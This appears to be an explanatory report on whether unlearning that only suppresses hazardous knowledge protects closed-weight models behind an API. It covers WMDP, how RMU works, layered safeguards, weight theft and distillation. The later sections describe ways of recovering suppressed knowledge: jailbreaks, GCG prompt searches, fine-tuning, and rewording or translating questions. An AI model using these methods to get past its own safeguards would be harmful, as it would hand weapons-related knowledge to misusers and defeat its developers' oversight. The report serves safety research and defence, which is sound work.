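# What unlearning that only suppresses knowledge is worth when a model's weights stay private

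## Unlearning, suppression and models served through an API

AI safety researchers use "machine unlearning" to mean changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or abilities, without retraining it from scratch. The idea grew out of privacy law. European data-protection rules give people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and researchers wondered whether a company could also remove one person's data from a model already trained on it. Language models brought a second use. Training data drawn from a large part of the internet probably includes text about making viruses more transmissible and breaking into networks, and a developer may want that knowledge removed from the model before the public gets access.

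A good deal of evidence suggests that the usual unlearning methods hide such knowledge rather than remove it. That is a serious defect in a model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does. But many developers keep the weights private and sell access, so customers can only exchange text with the model. How much misuse can hiding the knowledge prevent in that case?

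### Hiding knowledge and removing it

An unlearning method usually starts from two collections of text: a forget set, which holds the content the model should lose, and a retain set, on which the model should stay unchanged. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) say the goal is a model that neither exhibits nor retains the knowledge in the forget set and does as well as before on everything unrelated. A method can stop a model from exhibiting knowledge that it still retains.

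Unlearning can suppress knowledge or remove it. Suppressed knowledge stays in the weights, but the model does not show it under ordinary use. Similarly, a library can strike a book from its catalogue but leave it on the shelf. Readers who search the catalogue will conclude that the library does not own the book, though anyone who wanders the stacks may come across it. Removed knowledge is no longer in the weights, so getting it back takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. This is like pulping the book, since the library would then have to buy another copy to get it back.

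Removal is defined by how hard the knowledge is to recover because nobody can inspect a model and see whether a text is still there. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress that models differ from databases in this respect. An engineer can delete a row from a database, but no one can point to the weights that hold a given fact. Some knowledge, such as how to synthesize a toxic molecule, isn't a single fact, since the model pieces it together from patterns across many documents. The dependable way to remove a text is to train a new model without it. Researchers call this the gold standard, but it is often too expensive for large models. They therefore test for removal indirectly, for instance by relearning, in which they train the model a little further and measure how quickly the lost knowledge returns.

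Some researchers would keep the word "unlearning" for something narrower. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set within it, and $R = D \setminus F$ the rest. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, accept a procedure as unlearning only if the model it produces, $\Theta'$, is nearly indistinguishable from $\Theta_R$, a model trained on $R$ alone:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(P(\Theta'),\, P(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

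$P$ is the distribution of models that a randomized procedure can produce, $\mathrm{Dist}$ is a chosen measure of distance, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. This test works well when $F$ is a list of files, but bomb-making is a topic with no fixed boundary. Whether the model should lose only the assembly instructions or also the chemistry behind them is a policy decision that no training corpus settles. The strict test can also pass a model that still has the dangerous knowledge, if the remaining texts teach it. By this standard, most safety work called unlearning doesn't qualify, and Yoon and colleagues would call it suppression, obfuscation or alignment, depending on the method. The broader usage has persisted, though, and this report follows it.

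The inherency position, taken here as a premise, is that unlearning by gradient updates after training can only suppress knowledge, whatever objective the developer chooses. People hold it because supposedly unlearned knowledge has repeatedly come back, as Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues recount in *Position* (2026), and because gradient-based methods don't guarantee complete removal, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out. The position is contested, and some methods are still said to actually remove knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) presents a gradient-based one and reports precise removal even when the texts to keep are close in subject to the texts to forget.

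### The WMDP benchmark

Most of the experiments on hazardous knowledge use one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by academics and technical consultants at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions serve as a proxy by covering precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, because a public exam on building weapons would itself help people build them. Li, Pan and colleagues also removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Random guessing scores 25%.

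The paper has two versions, and later work causes some confusion by quoting both. The earlier version has 4,157 questions and the later one has 3,668. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning technique, breaks the 3,668 down into 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

Li and colleagues set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. A model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public questions as a proxy for more sensitive knowledge. Li and colleagues also reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge that a weapon-maker would need, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The inference from a low score fails if unlearning only suppresses knowledge. A low score then shows only that the model does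 not pick the right answer when asked in the ordinary way, and Yoon and colleagues accordingly describe WMDP as a measure of capability suppression.

The questions also correspond only loosely to the texts that researchers use as the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) reports a keyword check of whether any of the longer words in each correct answer occurs anywhere in the forget texts. The check found a match for 92.9% of biology answers but only 46.1% of cybersecurity answers, and many of the matches were coincidental. The high biology figure is expected, since the biology forget set includes the papers used to write the questions. In cybersecurity, however, a method that lowers the score to chance must have affected much more than the content of the texts it trained on.

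### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which became a standard object of study. Like nearly all other unlearning methods, it uses gradient updates, the same small, repeated weight adjustments that models learn by. Each adjustment lowers a number called the loss, so designing such a method largely means choosing a loss.

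The crudest choice is gradient ascent, which flips the sign of the ordinary training loss and so makes the model worse at predicting the forget texts. Other methods treat answers about the forbidden subject as the losing side of a comparison and train the model to disprefer them. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, group gradient ascent with methods that act mainly on the model's outputs, whereas RMU distorts what happens inside. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes the list to the next layer. RMU interferes partway up the stack:

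1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison, and choose one layer.
2. Draw a random direction $u$ in the space of that layer's activations, and stay with it for the whole run.
3. Feed in hazardous text and measure how far the activations lie from $c\,u$, the random direction stretched by a factor $c$. The squared distance is the forget loss. Lowering it drags the activations away from their normal values.
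4. Feed in harmless text and measure how far the activations lie from those of the frozen copy. This squared distance is the retain loss. Lowering it holds the activations where they were.
5. Add the two losses, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the sum, and repeat with fresh text.

As a formula, leaving out the averaging over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\| M_{\text{updated}}(x_f) - c\,u \|_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\,\| M_{\text{updated}}(x_r) - M_{\text{frozen}}(x_r) \|_2^2$$

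Here $x_f$ is text from the forget set, $x_r$ is text from the retain set, and $M$ gives the activations at the chosen layer. Raising the weight $\alpha$ protects the model's other abilities but makes forgetting harder. The right value seems to depend heavily on the model, since the earlier version of the paper uses 5,000 for one model and 7 for another. The procedure takes little compute, because adjusting only the chosen layer and the two below it was enough, and the authors tried runs of between 10 and 1,000 updates.

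That earlier version calls the method CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning) and has a more ambitious forget loss. Its authors gave the frozen model the prompt "You are a novice at" some hazardous topic, then the same prompt with "an expert" in place of "a novice", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They added a multiple of this difference to the model's normal activations and used the result as the target:

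$$M_{\text{frozen}}(x_f) + c\,\big(M_{\text{frozen}}(\text{novice}) - M_{\text{frozen}}(\text{expert})\big)$$

The method was originally meant to move the model towards a novice's understanding of the subject. The later version drops the novice and the expert and uses a random direction, which lowers the score nearly as much. The method therefore probably works by corrupting the signal that the later layers receive, rather than through the model's representation of what a novice knows. Yoon and colleagues classify methods of this type as obfuscation for much the same reason, because they disrupt how a model processes the subject without making it resemble a model that was never trained on it.

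### The first results, and the damage next door

The main results date from 2024 and concern Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model. MMLU, a general multiple-choice test with roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, measures what else the model lost. All figures are percentages of correct answers before and after unlearning.

| Test | CUT (earlier version) | RMU (later version) |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 → 29.3 | 63.7 → 31.2 |
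| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 → 24.9 | 44.0 → 28.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 65.0 → 45.0 |

This was a clear advance at the time. The authors also tried three older methods on the same model. None got the biology score below 43%, and all of them reduced general ability far more than the new method did. One lowered the biology score only to 55.2%, yet reduced the MMLU score to 41.5%.

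The last two rows of the table show the side effects of unlearning. The virology questions in MMLU are introductory, and after unlearning the model did no better than chance on them. This barely lowers the overall MMLU score, because virology is one of 57 subjects. Scores in more distant subjects changed little, with college biology falling only from 65.3% to 64.6% in the earlier version. The pattern was the same or worse on the larger Yi-34B, where computer security fell from 84% to 46%.

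The paper attributes this to the retain set, Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles that contains little to help the method distinguish dangerous virology from textbook material. The researchers had also collected retain texts on general biology and computing, but CUT did better when the retain set looked nothing like the forget set, apparently because related texts taught the model some of the forbidden material again. The problem also occurs in subjects unrelated to weapons. When the researchers used CUT to make the model forget law, its score on the neighbouring subject of jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Forgetting physics, however, hardly affected mathematics.

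This kind of damage affects how much unlearning is worth, regardless of whether hidden knowledge matters. Li and colleagues concluded that unlearning was more promising for biology, where some knowledge is mainly offensive, than for computer security, where defenders need most of what attackers know. They left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they doubted that the benefit would justify the loss.

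### What surrounds a model behind an API

In a closed-weight deployment, the developer keeps the weights on its own or contracted servers, and users reach the model only through an app or an API (an interface through which a customer's software sends requests). Users can send text, and often files and images, as many times as their account allows. They receive the model's output, sometimes with logits, the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens. The activations that RMU changes stay on the servers.

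The provider controls nearly everything else. It decides which version of the model answers, which standing instructions the model receives before the user's text, how long to keep records and which accounts to close. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved virologists and security professionals. This would spare defenders much of the damage described above, but only if the provider can verify who its customers are and what they want.

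Siddiqui and colleagues describe how such a system handles a request. A first screen may block the user's text, rewrite it or route it elsewhere. The model then writes a response, and a second screen may withhold it or cut parts of it. Monitoring runs throughout the exchange. Output classifiers are among these screens. They are separate models, or small probes that read the main model's activations, and they judge answers, often together with the prompts, and block dangerous exchanges without changing the main model's weights. Pretraining filtering, which leaves dangerous texts out of the training data so that the model never learns them, happens long before the model receives any requests.

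Unlearning and refusal training both act on the model itself. Refusal training is the safety training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, mostly by showing it examples of declining. It is also suppression, and openly so, since no one supposes that a model has forgotten what it declines to explain. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to answer what it was trained to refuse. If the model has only had refusal training, a successful jailbreak gets a fully competent answer. With RMU, the subject itself disrupts the model's activations, so a user who gets past the refusal may still get nonsense, which is the authors' main reason for wanting unlearning in closed models. The drawback for honest users is that a scrambled answer comes with no explanation, whereas a virology student who is refused at least knows that a rule is responsible.

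Since a provider can use all these safeguards together, unlearning should be judged by its marginal value, the misuse it prevents beyond what the other safeguards already prevent. This value depends on whether the user is a casual misuser, who tries ordinary prompts and publicly shared jailbreaks and gives up after modest effort, or a determined attacker, who will spend weeks, money or technical skill on getting past the safeguards.

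Fine-tuning APIs, a common service, give customers some of the access that open weights would. Customers upload their own examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. They never see the weights, but this further training can bring back suppressed knowledge. Barez and colleagues therefore list fine-tuning access, along with open release, as a threat that tests with prompts alone do not cover. If the provider unlearns once and then lets customers train, their training may undo the unlearning. Li and colleagues point out that a provider can always apply unlearning last, just before it serves the model. The provider would then have to repeat the unlearning for every customer's copy and check each time that the effects of the customer's own training, which is usually harmless, have survived.

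## What private weights change: reasoning from access and cost

Li and colleagues made the case for unlearning in closed models in 2024, in the paper that introduced WMDP. They started from the weaknesses of the alternatives. Attackers can jailbreak a model that has only had refusal training. A developer can filter dangerous texts out of the pretraining data, but customers with fine-tuning access can put the knowledge back. A company that keeps its weights has one advantage over a company that publishes them, because it can go on changing the model until the moment it answers a customer. Li and colleagues proposed using that advantage for unlearning, and they expected three benefits:

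1. Released models are cleaner. Products and later models built on an unlearned model do not inherit dangerous knowledge that nobody meant to pass on.
2. Malicious customers gain less from a fine-tuning API, because the provider can unlearn what their training put in.
3. Jailbreaks yield less, because a model that no longer refuses still has nothing dangerous to tell.

The claim about jailbreaks, as Li and colleagues worded it, assumes that unlearning removes knowledge, since they wrote that unlearned models "lack the hazardous knowledge" a malicious user would need. Some evidence for removal came from linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Li and colleagues trained the probes to pick the right answers to half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, so they concluded that their method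 does more than mask the knowledge. An appendix to the same paper gives contrary evidence. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity texts, its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. The model may have learned some of this from the new texts, but Li and colleagues accepted that the method offers no protection once attackers hold the weights.

An unlearning method that only suppresses knowledge still protects against jailbreaks, though less strongly than one that removes it. The provider only needs the knowledge to be out of reach of anything a customer can type. Many jailbreaks work on the model's willingness to answer, for instance by presenting a harmful request as educational, which Siddiqui and colleagues describe as a widely exploited trick. It isn't obvious that changing the pretext would repair activations that RMU has scrambled. Some other prompt might, and only experiments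 can show whether one does.

If the provider unlearns only before customers fine-tune their copies, unlearning must remove the knowledge to protect against malicious fine-tuning. Suppression may be enough if the provider unlearns each copy again afterwards, since the customer then again sees only text.

Of the benefits promised for unlearning, cleaner models to build on are the most undermined when knowledge is only suppressed. Building on a model often means training it further, and Siddiqui and colleagues warn that unlearned knowledge can re-emerge by accident as well as by design. A company that applied unlearning to its base model and then trained it into a chat assistant could not assume that the effect had lasted. Products that call the finished model through an API and never train it still get the benefit.

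### Ways back to suppressed knowledge

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, sort the known methods of recovery into two families. Input-space attacks change only the model's input, while model tampering attacks change its weights or its activations as it runs. They consider tampering a direct threat when a model is open, when its weights leak or when customers can fine-tune it through an API. The table lists the main routes, the access each one needs, whether keeping the weights private blocks it and, for comparison, whether true removal does.

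| Route | What the attacker needs | Does an API close it? | Would removal close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, including jailbreaks | An account | No | Yes |
| Supplying the missing facts in the prompt | An account, and the facts from another source | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | The weights or a fine-tuning API | Only if the provider offers no fine-tuning, or unlearns again afterwards | Largely, since the attacker would have to teach the subject from the start |
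| Editing activations as the model runs | The weights, on a machine the attacker controls | Yes | Yes |
| Pruning, which means deleting selected weights | The weights | Yes | Yes |

Supplying the facts in the prompt works because language models can pick up a task from material there, an ability known as in-context learning. Someone who has already gathered the relevant papers may want the model only to explain and combine them, which it can do without having seen them in training, so even cleanly removing the knowledge from the weights doesn't help. RMU, a cruder method that disrupts a whole subject, might protect better because it distorts the model's activations whenever hazardous text passes through, including text the user pasted in.

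Private weights also hinder some attacks that consist only of a prompt. GCG is an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply when a user adds it to a request. The search uses gradients, which can't be computed without the weights, so a customer of a closed model would have to find the string on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* nevertheless lists GCG among the attacks available to anyone who can query a model.

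The same survey rates suppression lower than the table might suggest. It divides attackers into black-box (they can only send prompts), gray-box (they also know something about the model's design or the unlearning method) and white-box (they have the weights). According to the survey, suppression works against casual black-box users but fails against a determined one who searches systematically. The survey treats true forgetting as the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge, and by that standard suppression is worth nothing for this purpose. It finds no method that reliably achieves true forgetting.

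However, the survey's standard requires a defence to hold against everyone who might seek hazardous knowledge, from people with only an account to people with the weights. A company that keeps its weights private excludes the attackers with the most access. The survey also recommends choosing a method to suit the attackers a particular deployment faces. On that advice, suppression may be a reasonable choice behind an API even though it would be a poor one for an open model.

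The attacks that a provider blocks by keeping weights private and offering no fine-tuning are also the strongest. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks against 65 versions of one small open model, after they or others had tried to make each version unlearn hazardous biology. On 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack.

The attacks are related, though. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns in many measurements, and found that three components explained 89% of the variation in attack success. They suggest that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. The results of several kinds of tampering also helped predict which models were vulnerable to prompt attacks. If a model's hidden knowledge returns easily under tampering, the provider has some reason to fear prompts that nobody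 has tried yet, even though customers will never have access to the weights.

### What a higher cost does

A safeguard that determined people can get past may still stop others. Li and colleagues described the effect of unlearning as a higher barrier to entry, and for cyberattacks they expected it to work mainly on people with little skill. A simple model helps to see how much such a barrier might be worth. Divide the people who want to misuse a model into types. Let $n_i$ be the number of people of type $i$, $h_i$ the harm that one of them might do with the model's help, and $p_i(c)$ the chance that such a person persists when a useful answer costs $c$ in time, money and skill. The expected harm is

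$$H(c) = \sum_i n_i \, p_i(c) \, h_i$$

and a safeguard that raises the cost from $c$ to $c'$ prevents

$$H(c) - H(c') = \sum_i n_i \, h_i \, \big[\,p_i(c) - p_i(c')\,\big].$$

The relevant cost, $c$, is that of the least costly route, because people have no reason to take a more costly one. If suppression makes prompting cost more than fine-tuning through an API, $c$ rises only to the cost of fine-tuning. Sources outside the model also count as routes. Li and colleagues conceded that their method would leave the risk unaddressed if open models caught up with closed ones. An open model of equal ability limits $c$ to the cost of getting the knowledge from that model, whatever safeguards the closed model has.

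Attacks also get easier over time. A working jailbreak may take weeks to find, but other people can then copy it in a minute. Li and colleagues describe a similar pattern in software exploits. Finding a weakness in a valuable target and writing the exploit can take years, but once somebody packages it for general use, people with much less skill can run it. An estimate of $c$ based on the first attacker's effort would therefore be far too high for later attackers, unless the provider notices the trick and blocks it.

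In this invented example, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, a thousand people want to misuse a model. Nine hundred are casual misusers with a harm weight of 1 each, 95 are more persistent with a weight of 10 each, and five are determined attackers with a weight of 200 each. Everyone persists unless a safeguard stops them. Suppression stops all the casual misusers, the provider's other safeguards stop 99% of them, and neither stops anyone else.

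| Type of user | Number | Weight | Harm with no safeguard | Suppression only | Other safeguards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 900 | 1 | 900 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Persistent | 95 | 10 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Determined | 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 2,850 | 1,950 | 1,959 | 1,950 |

As the only safeguard, suppression cuts the harm by about 32%, from 2,850 to 1,950. If the other safeguards are already in place, it cuts the harm by about 0.5%, from 1,959 to 1,950. Suppression works equally well in both cases, but in the second the other safeguards have already deterred almost everyone it could have stopped.

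These percentages depend heavily on the invented numbers. If each determined attacker had a weight of 2,000 instead of 200, suppression on its own would cut the harm by only about 8%. But a popular model might attract 90,000 casual misusers instead of 900. The other safeguards would then let 900 through, and adding suppression would again cut the remaining harm by 32%.

The example also assumes that suppression affects only casual misusers, but the result would change a lot if it stopped even a few others. Stopping one persistent user in ten would prevent 95 units of harm, more than ten times what suppression prevents among all the casual misusers whom the other safeguards missed. Stopping a single determined attacker would prevent 200 units. A provider with good screening should therefore care mostly about whether suppression defeats or delays people who have already got past the screens.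 Estimating that effect would require data on real misusers in place of the invented numbers.

### Whether the layers fail together

The last column of the example depends on the generous assumption that suppression stops every casual misuser the other safeguards missed. Something about these people's requests got them past those safeguards, and the same thing might get them past suppression.

Combining several safeguards so that none has to be perfect is known as defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) borrows the idea from nuclear reactor safety and computer security, where the layers are supposed to be independent as well as numerous. The requirement of independence follows from how probabilities combine. If $A$ is the event that one layer fails and $B$ the event that another does, then

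$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\, P(B \mid A).$$

Suppose an output classifier misses 5% of dangerous exchanges and suppression fails in 20% of all dangerous exchanges. If the two fail independently, both fail in 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, so adding suppression removes four fifths of the failures that the classifier leaves. But if suppression fails in 80% of the exchanges that the classifier misses, both fail in 0.05 × 0.80, or 4%, and adding suppression removes only one fifth. Someone who tested each layer separately would measure 5% and 20% in both cases and could not tell them apart.

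*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that ten techniques that always fail together give no more protection than one. For research priorities, this means that a technique with unusual failures can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest. Suppose the developer improved the classifier's partner so that it failed only 10% of the time overall, but in half of the 5% of exchanges that the classifier misses. Both layers would then fail in 2.5% of exchanges, compared with 1% for the weaker but independent partner, which fails 20% of the time.

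Suppression is plausibly that kind of partner. Classifiers and refusal training both depend on recognizing a dangerous request, whereas RMU reacts to the subject matter itself. A user who hides a dangerous aim behind an innocent story may get past both but still have to mention the virus, which can trigger RMU.

However, developers train all three defenses on examples of dangerous text, mostly in ordinary language, so an unusual encoding or a request broken into harmless-looking pieces might get past all of them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that unlearning has not proved meaningfully more robust than safety fine-tuning, since both mainly obscure the knowledge. That finding comes largely from attacks with full access to the weights, so it is weaker evidence about attacks through prompts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and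 test, cites evidence that the errors of different models grow more alike as the models become more capable. A provider that builds its classifier from a close relative of the model it guards should therefore expect the two to share some blind spots.

Failure rates of this kind also describe an average request, whereas attackers send atypical ones and try again when they fail. If both layers fail together in 1% of attempts and attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 4% the chance is 98%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a person who has learned nothing from 50 failures may well fail 50 more times. A provider that keeps records can also close the account long before the hundredth attempt. Much of the protection against repeated attempts therefore comes from monitoring, which is possible only because the model runs on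 the provider's own machines.

One event can also disable several layers at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* gives the example of a bomb that fell from an aircraft as the aircraft broke up. The bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up made two more ineffective, so only one was left to prevent an explosion.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a milder case in August 2026, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate them. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these conversations. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the logging of flagged conversations, which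 should have revealed the failure. About 50,000 people had this access, and many of the firms that hired them did little to screen them.

Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. Most of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. So suppression would probably have prevented little or no harm here. Changing the weights still has an advantage, because a setting that turns off a separate classifier doesn't affect them. An unlearned model would have kept giving poor answers about viruses for all eleven months, if Anthropic had given the contractors that version rather than an unrestricted one.

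The advantage would have applied to a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models. The contractors could use it without the biological classifiers for about two weeks, but nobody took its weights.

### Stolen weights

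A thief who took the weights would gain nearly everything the provider had withheld. The thief could run, fine-tune or inspect the model, the same freedoms that RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, lists for open models. The provider's screens, records and account limits would no longer apply, because they stay on its servers. The suppression would still be in the stolen weights, but Che and colleagues reversed the best unlearning methods they tried within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

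Only one person has to do this. If the restored model appears on the internet, everyone else can use it without technical knowledge of unlearning, and the cost $c$ falls to little more than that of running the model. In the invented example, the harm would go back up to 2,850, with or without suppression. The provider could not reverse this by withdrawing the model from its API, because strangers would still have copies of the file. The stolen model would still lack the dangerous texts that the developer filtered out before training, which is a large part of the appeal of pretraining filtering.

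The thief might not need to reverse the unlearning. Li and colleagues' plan to give approved experts the original model requires the provider to keep it. Companies now offer the same model at two levels of access. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in their system card as two configurations of one model. Fable 5, the one for general use, has additional safeguards against high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If a provider used unlearning to separate two such versions, a thief who could reach both sets of weights would take the unrestricted one.

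People usually judge how likely theft is by the five levels of security for model weights that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out in a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to US national security. The report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. It considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states.

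A newer assessment is slightly worse. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, recounts a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact level, but Anthropic's own August risk report supports the broader conclusion. In it, the company called security for its more capable models inadequate and treated sophisticated insiders and some state attacks as outside the scope of its current protections. It also said that no leading developer meets the standard.

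The harm from a theft would depend on what the thief did with the weights. If a state stole a model and kept it secret, casual misusers would gain no new access, and the state might already employ people who know the suppressed material. Suppression would then keep its value against ordinary users, but it would lose that value if the state passed the weights on or a careless thief let them leak. A provider that expected its weights to leak eventually would still have some reason to use suppression, because it does some good until then. But a provider should not count on suppression as a backup if its security fails, because a thief who has the weights can undo nearly all of it.

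A closed model can also be copied without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (September 2026) reported a warning from three US agencies that six China-based companies had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Suppression holds up better against distillation than against theft, because the copy learns from the original's answers. If the original produces nonsense about enhancing viruses, the copy will learn little about the subject from it, however many questions the copier asks, unless the copier first finds a way past the suppression. However, the copier's model may already have learned the subject from the public internet.

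## Experiments on recovering suppressed knowledge by prompts alone

An ordinary customer of a closed model can do little more than send it prompts. To test what prompts can recover, researchers mostly use small open models, unlearn a subject in them and then attack them with prompts. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, knew of no deployed system that used the methods they tested. Some of the attacks also rely on help that a real customer would not have.

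### Automated searches for a working prompt

Li and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in the WMDP paper. They took one biology question and one cybersecurity question, reworded each slightly so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer, and then ran GCG, an automated prompt search, on both the original model and a version unlearned with CUT. GCG extracted the answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a data-centre chip.

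Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and Li and colleagues call the experiment qualitative. GCG needs gradients, so the attacker had more access than any API customer, which makes the attack's failure more impressive. But GCG is normally used to get a model past a refusal, whereas CUT scrambles activations, so an attacker may have to give the search a different target. Doshi and Stickland report that Łucki and colleagues later recovered unlearned knowledge with a modified GCG.

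Other searches need only the model's replies. In *REBEL* (2026), one language model writes jailbreak prompts and repeatedly revises them based on the target's replies. The researchers tested it on small Llama models that had unlearned part of TOFU, a benchmark of facts about 200 invented authors. It recovered 60% of the facts from a model unlearned with SimNPO, which trains the model to disfavor the forbidden answers. Against another method, GradDiff, it raised leakage only from 1.75% to 8.25%. Models that scored near chance on a sample of 100 WMDP biology questions were also vulnerable.

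Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) adapted this search in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. Microsoft Research announced the study on its website on 30 November in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026). The team trained Llama-3.2-3B on all the TOFU biographies, applied four unlearning methods and asked each resulting model 40 questions about two of the authors they describe. They put each question in eight ways, including role-play, claims of authority and text for the model to complete. One model wrote the prompts, and another, trained on the true answers, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a success. When a prompt failed, the first model rewrote it and tried again.

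The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO, a close relative of SimNPO, 84.3% of the time against RMU, and 87.5% of the time against the model before unlearning. Taken at face value, these figures mean that unlearning gave almost no protection against someone who can only prompt the model.

These figures probably overstate the leakage. Gupta and colleagues don't report how a model that had never seen the two authors would score under the same attacks, and some of the answers are easy to guess. The recovered fact they showcase, for example, is that an author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. One of the team also checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the automated judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted an invented answer as a leak. The figure for RMU looks especially doubtful. Of the three RMU replies in the check, two described the fictional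 novelist as a writer of programming manuals, and the third added little to what was already in the question.

In other replies, models unlearned with NPO and a related method, AltPO, repeated whole sentences from the biographies word for word, which is hard to explain as guessing. The knowledge was clearly still in these models, and prompts could recover it.

The attack used only prompts, but the judge that guided the retries already knew the answers. Someone who wants a dangerous fact usually doesn't know it and can't easily tell a true reply from a confidently stated false one. A casual misuser could still type most of the individual prompts. The wording closest to a plain question succeeded between 77.5% and 82.5% of the time, so either the unlearning had barely worked or the judge was lenient. Running the same attack on a model trained without the two authors would help determine which,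 and the team already used such a model as the reference in its standard tests.

A judge that knows the answers causes more trouble in multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses at random among four options will hit the right one at least once in ten tries with probability

$$1 - (3/4)^{10} \approx 0.94.$$

A high success rate on WMDP therefore means little if the search may stop as soon as the right letter appears.

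### Asking the question differently

Rewording a question takes no special software. Doshi and Stickland tried about 40 variants of each question, including translations into 11 languages, versions in verse, versions without technical terms and versions preceded by five solved questions from another subject. They tested Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, each unlearned with RMU and with LLMU, an older method based on gradient ascent. The more than ten-fold rises in accuracy mentioned in their abstract start from scores of 1% and 3%. The table gives their results for WMDP biology as percentages of correct answers.

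| Model and method | Original model | After unlearning | Best variant | Correct when the model answered: plain question → best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 25.4 (Bengali) | 68.9 → 33.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 (Hindi) | 39.1 → 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 (Hindi) | 59.4 → 48.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 (solved maths questions) | 29.6 → 30.4 |

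After unlearning, the models scored below the 25% that guessing would give because they often gave no usable answer. Dividing the overall score by the score on answered questions gives the share they answered. Zephyr with RMU answered about 37% of the plain questions and 91% of the Hindi ones, which is why its score doubled. Its answers were no more accurate in Hindi, and only slightly more accurate than guesses.

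Llama with LLMU behaved differently. It answered about 5% of the plain questions and got 59% of those right. When the questions were translated into Hindi, it answered about 77% and got 49% right. A casual misuser with a translation tool could have recovered a good part of what that model knew. But in cybersecurity, no variant raised any of the four models above 25%.

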